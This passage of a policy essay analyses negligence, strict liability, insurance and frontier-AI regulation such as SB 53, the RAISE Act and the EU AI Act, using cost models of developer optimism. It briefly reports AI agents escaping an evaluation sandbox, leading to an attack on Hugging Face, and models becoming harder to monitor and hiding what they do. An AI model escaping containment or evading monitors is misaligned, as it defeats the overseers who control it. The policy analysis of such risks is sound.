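Ramakrishnan thinks negligence is a better rule for AI developers than strict liability, partly because much of a model's benefit goes to people who don't pay the developer. For example, a freely available model that finds software flaws may help some attackers and many more defenders. A strictly liable developer pays for the harm from the attacks but receives little of the benefit to defenders, so it may withhold a model that does more good than harm.

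Mild optimism can partly offset this effect. Suppose the five rounds of activity in the earlier example are worth 12, 10, 8, 6 and 3 to society, but the developer receives only 80 percent of this value. If it judges the risk correctly, it runs one round and the net social gain is 3. At k = 0.64, it runs two rounds and the net gain is 3.5, even though it takes less care.

Ramakrishnan also argues that negligence works better when an accident would bankrupt the developer, because taking care can still free it from liability. He illustrates this with a developer that has $5 billion in assets, could cause a catastrophe costing $200 billion, and can choose among three safety programmes.

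| Safety programme | Cost | Chance of catastrophe | Developer's total cost under strict liability | Total cost to society |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 2% | $100 million | $4 billion |
| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $60 million | $2.01 billion |
| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $75 million | $1.05 billion |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $205 million | $400 million |

A strictly liable developer chooses the basic programme. Ramakrishnan says a negligence rule would give it a significant incentive to adopt the stronger ones. His figures support this for the advanced programme. If a court requires that programme, the developer pays $50 million for it to avoid a total cost of $60 million. But the developer won't pay $200 million for the comprehensive programme, which is best for society, because it expects to lose only $100 million if it takes no precautions. It would adopt the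 comprehensive programme only if it had assets of at least $30 billion under negligence, or $37.5 billion under strict liability.

Optimism further weakens the argument. The developer adopts the advanced programme only if k is at least 0.8. Ramakrishnan grants that real companies may not be fully rational, but thinks the stakes are large enough for them to respond. That is less reassuring if companies underestimate the stakes. His point that a company's lawyers can urge it to follow best practice as protection against lawsuits may be stronger, because it gives managers a reason to take precautions even if they dismiss the engineers' warnings.

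Ramakrishnan and Weil also disagree about whether negligence can cover the decision to release a model. Weil says courts ask only whether the developer took reasonable precautions, and if nobody knows how to prevent a failure, there is no precaution the developer should have taken. Ramakrishnan replies that releasing a model despite such a danger can itself be careless. As Lord Reid, a judge in Britain's House of Lords, said of a cricket ground in 1951, if people can't play there without creating a substantial risk, they shouldn't play there at all. If courts followed this approach, negligence would also discourage developers from doing too much of a dangerous activity. But courts would then have to decide whether a model's benefits justified its risks, which is much harder than deciding whether a developer left out a standard safeguard.

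Ramakrishnan would help victims by letting a jury infer negligence when a model clearly malfunctions, for example by encouraging a user to commit suicide. Courts might go further and make the developer prove that it was careful. But the more often careful developers lose, the less they gain by being careful. If careful developers are never held liable, a developer that can pay for all the harm takes due care as long as k is at least 0.25. That threshold rises to 0.34 if careful developers lose half their cases, and to 0.48 if they lose 80 percent. If they always lose, the rule is the same as strict liability.

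Developers must also know what due care requires. Choi (2024), in *Negligence Liability for AI Developers*, wants the law to examine the people who build AI systems, not only the systems. According to Ramakrishnan, Choi has also suggested a professional standard like the one for doctors. Courts have traditionally judged doctors by what other doctors do. Developers could easily learn such a standard, but it will be too lax if the whole industry underestimates risk. Before the 2026 incidents, both OpenAI and Anthropic watched their evaluations less closely than other uses of their models, so a court that relied on common practice might have found neither negligent.

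Ramakrishnan suggests that legislatures might penalise a developer that causes a catastrophe after omitting a precaution that a comparable developer uses. That would hold developers to the practice of the most careful one, at least for that precaution, but it wouldn't help with a danger they had all overlooked.

His most serious concern is that liability may discourage developers from learning about the risks. If a company investigates a danger, plaintiffs can use its records to show that it knew about the danger, which can lead to punitive damages. An optimistic developer already thinks there is little to find, and fear of lawsuits gives it another reason not to investigate.

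A large judgment can also make a developer more reckless. Suppose the developer with assets of 2,500 causes an accident and expects to owe 2,000. It then has only 500 left to lose, so even with accurate beliefs it reduces its care from 49 to 21. Ramakrishnan fears that a developer in this position might race ahead in the hope of earning enough to survive. In 2024 he thought it might be too early for detailed AI regulation, but he now thinks rules that apply before harm occurs are urgently needed.

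### Whether insurers will correct the developers

Weil's answer to optimism depends on whether insurers can judge the risk. Schwarcz and Wolff doubt that they can, because insurers struggled to judge the risk of cyberattacks. Companies rarely had to report attacks, so insurers had little data, and attackers kept changing their methods. Insurers didn't expect the surge of ransomware claims in 2019 and 2020, and they doubled or tripled many customers' premiums.

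Insurers also struggled to tell careful customers from careless ones. They relied on questionnaires that missed important technical details, partly because customers disliked anything more intrusive. Most premiums depended on a company's revenue or industry, so better security did little to reduce them. A developer with this kind of insurance would have less reason to take care than an uninsured one.

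Schwarcz and Wolff expect many AI risks to be at least as hard to insure as cyber risks. They make an exception for accidents such as self-driving car crashes, which are visible and frequent enough to produce good data. For other risks, they think insurers might help customers avoid lawsuits without making them safer. In cyber insurance, lawyers supplied by insurers sometimes kept investigators from recording which safeguards had been in place, because plaintiffs might have used the information in court.

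In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) is more hopeful, though he works for a company that insures AI. He argues that insurers can help most where liability and competition are least effective, as with catastrophes that harm people outside the market. He lists founders' overconfidence among the problems that insurance could correct, but agrees that this is unlikely to happen by itself. Weil and Arnold (2025) also pointed out to a California working group, which had suggested relying on insurance alone, that developers would have little to insure against without liability.

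In a formal model by Chen et al., making companies pay more than the actual harm for ordinary AI accidents can increase social welfare. For extreme risks, where full liability is impractical, regulation can work better than liability.

In practice, many insurers have been reducing their exposure to AI. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* cites an April 2026 report that state insurance commissioners had approved more than 80 percent of insurers' requests to exclude AI-related damage from corporate policies. According to Tech Policy Press, this caution could make AI safer, just as insurers' worries about cyberattacks helped make multi-factor authentication standard. Schwarcz and Wolff agree that many insurers required multi-factor authentication, but say insurers often lacked good evidence about which safeguards worked best.

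An insurance exclusion for AI losses makes a company bear those losses itself again. If the company can pay and judges the risk well, it may take more care than it did under a policy whose terms did not depend on its precautions. A company that underestimates the risk will respond much less, and one with few assets may leave its victims uncompensated.

Some insurers sell cover for AI. Munich Re has insured the performance of AI systems since 2018, and in 2025 a start-up called Armilla began offering policies against errors by chatbots and other AI tools, backed by insurers at Lloyd's of London. These products mainly serve businesses that sell or use AI tools, and they cover frequent, limited losses that insurers can learn from.

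## Which rules for AI replace the developer's risk estimate?

Liability leaves a developer to act on its own estimate of the risk, and few insurers yet have a better one. A regulation can avoid relying on that estimate by specifying the precaution, as a rule requiring sprinklers does. But if a law only requires developers to assess their own risks and take whatever precautions they consider adequate, a developer that underestimates the risk can comply fully without becoming any safer.

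Whether an AI rule corrects a developer's optimism about risk depends on who decides how much precaution is enough. Under most current rules the developer decides, sometimes with an outsider checking its work, and the state rarely makes the decision itself.

### Developers that write their own standards

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers (those with annual revenue above $500 million) to publish a safety framework and follow it. According to Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI*, the framework must explain how the company identifies, assesses and mitigates catastrophic risks. The law defines a catastrophe as an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in damage, but it sets no limit on how likely one may be. The developer decides when a model counts as dangerous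 and which safeguards it will then apply.

California's Attorney General can seek up to $1 million per violation. Steptoe's *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act* gives examples of violations, such as failing to publish the framework or to report a serious incident, but does not include writing a framework that is too lax.

Lawmakers softened the bill before passing it. According to a California Legislature analysis, they lowered the maximum penalty from $10 million, among other changes, and exempted false statements that a developer made in good faith and that were reasonable in the circumstances. A developer that sincerely underestimates its risk acts in good faith, and with a new technology it will often be hard to show that its statements were unreasonable.

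New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, also relies on the developer's own framework. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that an amendment adopted California's revenue threshold and cut the maximum penalties by 90 percent, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for any later one. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will be able to make rules. The office might use that power to narrow developers' discretion.

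A law that fixes the acceptable risk but leaves the estimate to the developer can work worse than liability. In the running example, the accident probability at optimal care is 20 percent, so suppose the law forbids any higher risk. A developer with belief ratio k stops adding care once its risk estimate, k/(1+x), falls to 0.2, so it spends 5k − 1 on care. Under strict liability it would spend 5√k − 1, which is more whenever k is below 1.

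| Belief ratio (k) | Care, strict liability | True total cost | Care, 20% limit that the developer measures | True total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 9 | 4 | 9 |
| 0.64 | 3 | 9.25 | 2.2 | 10.0 |
| 0.36 | 2 | 10.3 | 0.8 | 14.7 |
| 0.16 | 1 | 13.5 | 0 | 25 |

A liable developer keeps adding care as long as it expects to save more in damages than the care costs. Under the limit, a developer stops adding care once it thinks it has complied, and an optimistic developer thinks so too early. The limit doesn't make an optimistic developer take more care if that developer is already strictly liable and can pay damages.

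### Outsiders who check the developer's work

In July 2026 Illinois became the third state to regulate frontier developers and the first to require outside audits. Its law, SB 315, takes effect on January 1, 2027, but the duties to write a framework and undergo audits start a year later, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). From then on, developers with revenue above $500 million must hire an independent third party to audit them every year. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) puts the maximum penalty at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

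The Illinois audit checks compliance, and much of what a developer must comply with is a framework it wrote itself. Suppose a developer's framework promises care of 4 but its staff deliver only 2. If the audit gets them to deliver 4, the total cost falls from 10.3 to 9. But a developer with k = 0.16 that promises care of 1 and delivers it will pass the audit, and the total cost will stay at 13.5.

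The White House Accord on Super Intelligence has a similar limit. The heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta and Nvidia, Elon Musk for xAI, and OpenAI's president signed it on September 29, 2026. Each company promises internal controls, a team to check them, an outside auditor or evaluator, and oversight by an independent committee of its board. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) reproduces the text. The auditor assesses whether the controls "are operating as intended", but the company decides what they are intended to do.

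Such an auditor might have caught one of OpenAI's mistakes before the attack on Hugging Face and missed another. The sandbox was supposed to keep agents off the internet and didn't, so a good audit might have found the fault. But OpenAI had never planned to use the missing monitors in those evaluations, so an auditor who checked only the controls OpenAI had chosen would not have reported their absence.

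The accord isn't legally enforceable. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that it doesn't provide for a common government-appointed auditor or a single testing method. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), the White House announced in December that the companies had agreed to hire an auditor by December 31, 2026 and to have minimum internal standards by January 31, 2027.

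California's governor also signed SB 813, a law on outside evaluation, on September 9, 2026. The statute, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), requires a state agency to set criteria by January 1, 2028 for designating "independent verification organizations". These auditors must show that they can assess an AI system's risks rather than only check paperwork. Developers don't have to hire one. A court can consider an audit as evidence, but the audit doesn't decide the case.

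An earlier version of the law would have created a state commission to write minimum standards for assessing AI systems and more advanced safety standards, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. The enacted law has no such commission. Voluntary evaluation has the same weakness as voluntary insurance, because a developer that sees little danger has little reason to pay for an outside assessment.

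### The European Union's reserve powers

The EU's AI Act requires companies whose general-purpose models pose "systemic risk" to evaluate their models, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. The law presumes systemic risk for models trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Companies can show compliance by following a Code of Practice, under which each company sets its own criteria for acceptable risk and justifies them to the EU's AI Office. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, said in ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) that companies must also have outside experts test very capable models.

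Up to this point, the European system resembles the American ones. But Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that since August 2, 2026, the European Commission can evaluate a model itself, restrict access to it, and fine the company up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million. The developer makes the first estimate of the risk, but the Commission can replace it with its own.

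So far the Commission has mainly requested information. It sent its first formal requests on August 24, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. In November it asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information about their safety incidents. Virkkunen told reporters that requests for information always come first and that investigations could follow.

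### How little the state decides for itself

Some rules in the AI Act apply regardless of the company's view of the risk. For example, the Act bans social scoring outright and, with limited exceptions, emotion recognition in workplaces. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) puts the maximum fine for breaking these bans at €35 million or 7 percent of turnover, whichever is higher. But the bans cover particular uses of AI, and none of the laws described here requires a developer to get approval before it trains or releases a frontier model.

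| Rule | Status in December 2026 | Who sets the acceptable risk | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | In force | Developer | $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act | Starts January 2027 | Developer | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Illinois SB 315 | Starts January 2027, audits from 2028 | Developer; an auditor checks compliance | $1 million, then $3 million |
| California SB 813 | Starts January 2027, criteria due by 2028 | Nobody; evaluation is voluntary | None for skipping an audit |
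| White House accord | Signed; auditors due by December 31 | Developer; an auditor checks its controls | None |
| EU AI Act, frontier models | In force; fines possible since August 2026 | Developer, unless the Commission intervenes | 3% of turnover or €15 million, and restricted access |

Congress has passed no comprehensive AI law. The leading House bill, the FRONTIER Act, covers developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations. Its original text would stop states from adding their own duties on risk transparency, audits and incident reporting. *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026) reports that Lori Trahan, who co-wrote the bill with one other member, now wants stronger state laws to survive. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that her revision would also add audits where AI systems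 help to build new models. The roundup also mentions a business leaders' group that wants the government to have the power to stop developers from deploying catastrophically risky models.

Nolan (2026) reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* that the White House discussed further rules for frontier models with the main developers in August but kept the rules private. Outsiders therefore can't tell whose risk estimate those rules use.

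The penalties vary even more than the duties. Suppose a developer saves 50 million, in dollars or euros, by leaving out a required safeguard. A $3 million penalty wouldn't deter it even if it were certain to be caught, unless the state could count the omission as many violations. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the EU maximum is €600 million, which is enough if the developer believes it has at least a one in twelve chance of paying it. But a developer that writes its own standard can also avoid a penalty for breaking it by promising less, so raising the penalty may produce weaker frameworks.

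### Would a regulator choose the wrong precautions?

The main argument for leaving the decision to developers is that they know more, because they trained the models and have run most of the tests. The EU's evaluation unit has 36 staff, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). A handful of models now exceed 10²⁶ operations, the threshold in the state laws, but Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* cites projections of about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. The EU's threshold is a tenth as high, so its unit has more models to examine.

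Technology may also change faster than the rules. In *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026), the Utah legislator Doug Fiefia objects to a federal proposal that would block state laws for three years, because "Three years is a lifetime in AI." A safeguard that the law requires today might be useless against next year's models, and developers would still have to pay for it.

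Suppose that, in the running example, a rule requires spending 4 on a precaution that works at first and later becomes worthless. While it works, the total cost is 9. Afterwards the 4 is wasted, and the developer also spends whatever it would choose under strict liability. If the regulator revises the rule every two years, the rule is better than liability alone only if the precaution keeps working for long enough.

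| Belief ratio (k) | Total cost, liability alone | Total cost once the precaution is worthless | Months out of 24 it must work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.64 | 9.25 | 13.25 | 22.6 |
| 0.36 | 10.3 | 14.3 | 18 |
| 0.16 | 13.5 | 17.5 | 11.3 |

The objection is therefore very strong if the developer is only mildly optimistic, but even a rule that is obsolete half the time is worthwhile if the developer misses most of the risk.

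A regulator can reduce the problem by requiring a result instead of a method. For example, it could require that a model fail to escape from its sandbox in a set number of attempts, and let the developer choose how to achieve that. Such a rule lasts longer, but if the developer runs the attempts, the rule still depends on the developer's own measurement.

Developers could also know more than regulators and still estimate risk less accurately. As the earlier comparison of errors showed, a mandate does better when the regulator's estimate is off by a smaller factor than the developer's. OpenAI already used monitors elsewhere, so a regulator could have required them on its evaluations without understanding the models better than OpenAI did. Still, the July attack surprised outside specialists too, and a regulator can correct a developer's optimism only to the extent that the regulator doesn't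 share it.

### Accepting the developer's figure or measuring the risk

Suppose a developer with k = 0.16 tells the regulator that the chance of an accident at a care level of 4 is 3.2 percent, when it is actually 20 percent. If the regulator calculates the best standard from the developer's figure, it will require care of 1. The developer would have chosen that level under strict liability anyway, so the total cost is still 13.5.

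Suppose the regulator ignores the figure and runs 20 trials of its own, using safeguards that cost 4, in a controlled setting where a failure does no harm. On average four trials will fail, but the regulator may see more or fewer.

| Failures in 20 trials | Chance of this result | Regulator's estimate | Care it requires | True total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 0% | 0 | 25 |
| 1 | 6% | 5% | 1.5 | 11.5 |
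| 2 | 14% | 10% | 2.5 | 9.6 |
| 4 | 22% | 20% | 4 | 9 |
| 6 | 11% | 30% | 5.1 | 9.2 |
| 8 | 2% | 40% | 6.1 | 9.6 |

The regulator's estimate is wrong by a factor of two or more about a quarter of the time, but the total cost averaged over every possible result is about 9.5. This is lower than the total cost under strict liability for any developer with a belief ratio below about 0.53.

Too few trials can be worse than none. With five trials, there is a one in three chance that none will fail. If the regulator took zero failures to mean zero risk, it would require no care, and the average cost would be 14.5, more than if it had accepted the developer's figure. If it counted a clean result as half a failure, the average would fall to about 9.4, though partly by luck, since half a failure in five trials gives an estimate of 10 percent and the true rate here is 20 percent.

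Real failures may also be much rarer. If the true rate were 1 percent, the regulator would need about 400 trials to estimate it as accurately as it does here with 20. The regulator would also need to know how much extra care reduces the risk, which the calculation assumes it already knows.

Errors in one direction are more worrying than noise because more trials don't remove them. The Commission has asked OpenAI and Anthropic about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). If models hide some of what they do, the regulator's count will be too low, as the developer's is.

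### Where an independent estimate could come from

An audit gives the regulator a risk estimate separate from the developer's only if the auditor measures the risk and the regulator sees the result. Under the White House accord, auditors report to a committee of the company's board. The accord's text includes no commitment to share their findings with the government.

Who chooses the auditor matters too. SB 813 lets designated auditors take payment from the companies they assess, provided that neither the payment nor its size depends on the result. This removes the most obvious conflict of interest, but a developer can still choose a lenient auditor. Suppose three honest auditors would put a risk at 40, 100 and 250 percent of its true level. If the state assigned one at random, a standard based on the auditor's estimate would have an average total cost of 9.7. If the developer chose the auditor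 with the lowest estimate, the cost would be 10.1. That is still well below 13.5, so an auditor chosen by the developer can help a lot if the developer is very optimistic.

**Embedded evaluators**, outsiders who work inside a company for long periods, could learn things that an annual audit would miss. They would see the tests in which nothing went wrong as well as the failures, so they could calculate a failure rate. The outside researchers who studied the July attack had some of this access, but only afterward and for a few days.

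Evaluators who only read the developer's analyses may share its blind spots. To produce a separate estimate, they need to run their own tests, including ones the developer thinks are pointless. They also need to report to someone other than the developer, because an executive who discounts warnings from the company's own engineers can discount the evaluators' warnings too.

**Incident reports.** A regulator can estimate the risk from a count of escapes only if it also knows how many tests the developer ran. Virkkunen told ECO that the Commission receives incident reports but has no overall picture, and that it has learned of some cases from the press. The Commission has now asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents occurred.

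A developer that underestimates risk can also report too few incidents, because it monitors less. Virkkunen said that companies sometimes don't know what their own agents are doing. Suppose two developers each run 50 tests and each have five escapes. One monitors every test and reports all five. The other, which thinks escapes are very unlikely, monitors one test in five and reports the one escape it finds. The second developer appears five times safer only because it monitored fewer tests. To avoid this, a regulator would have to require monitoring as well as reporting, and check what share of the tests each developer monitored.

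A narrow definition of an incident can further reduce the evidence the state receives. According to the California Legislature analysis, lawmakers narrowed some categories in SB 53 to incidents that cause harm. Near misses are much more common than disasters, so the state would learn more about the risk from them.

**Government testing.** The Commission's power to evaluate models is the most direct way to get a risk estimate that doesn't come from the developer. The AI Office has appointed a lead scientific adviser to support this work, according to Mätzler. But in an open letter summarised by Uuk, three civil society groups, some members of the European Parliament and several researchers argue that the AI Act's most demanding duties still rest on what companies declare about themselves. They ask the EU to build the capacity to verify companies' claims, including their evaluation results.

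### The most optimistic developer

When developers write their own standards, the most optimistic developer writes the weakest one. Suppose five developers each adopt a framework that requires the care they would choose under strict liability, and a regulator then sets a minimum care level of 3 for all of them.

| Belief ratio (k) | Care under own framework | True total cost | Care with a minimum of 3 | True total cost |
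|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.56 | 5.25 | 9.25 | 5.25 | 9.25 |
| 1 | 4 | 9 | 4 | 9 |
| 0.64 | 3 | 9.25 | 3 | 9.25 |
| 0.36 | 2 | 10.3 | 3 | 9.25 |
| 0.16 | 1 | 13.5 | 3 | 9.25 |

Under their own frameworks, the most optimistic developer accounts for about 35 percent of the five developers' expected accidents. The minimum reduces the average cost from 10.3 to 9.2, and only the two most optimistic developers have to change their behavior.

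The regulator can find this minimum without its own risk estimate, because 3 is the median of the five frameworks. California already makes large developers publish their frameworks, so a state could require every developer to take at least the median precaution. This rule would replace the most optimistic developer's estimate with its competitors' estimates. It wouldn't help with a danger that most developers overlook, and the companies that chose to build frontier models may all be more optimistic than those that stayed out. Developers might also weaken their frameworks if they knew the state would use them to set the minimum.

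A minimum level of care also does little to stop a project that shouldn't go ahead. In the earlier selection example, a project was worth 6 to any firm but had a true cost of 9. A strictly liable firm with a belief ratio of 0.4 went ahead because it expected a cost of 5.3. If that firm must spend 4 on care, it expects to pay another 2 in damages, for a total of 6, so the project no longer looks profitable. But a firm with a belief ratio of 0.3 expects a total of only 5.5 and still goes ahead. To stop that firm, the state would need the power to refuse permission. The Commission can keep a model off the European market, but that doesn't prevent a developer from training or testing the model, and the attack on Hugging Face came from a test.
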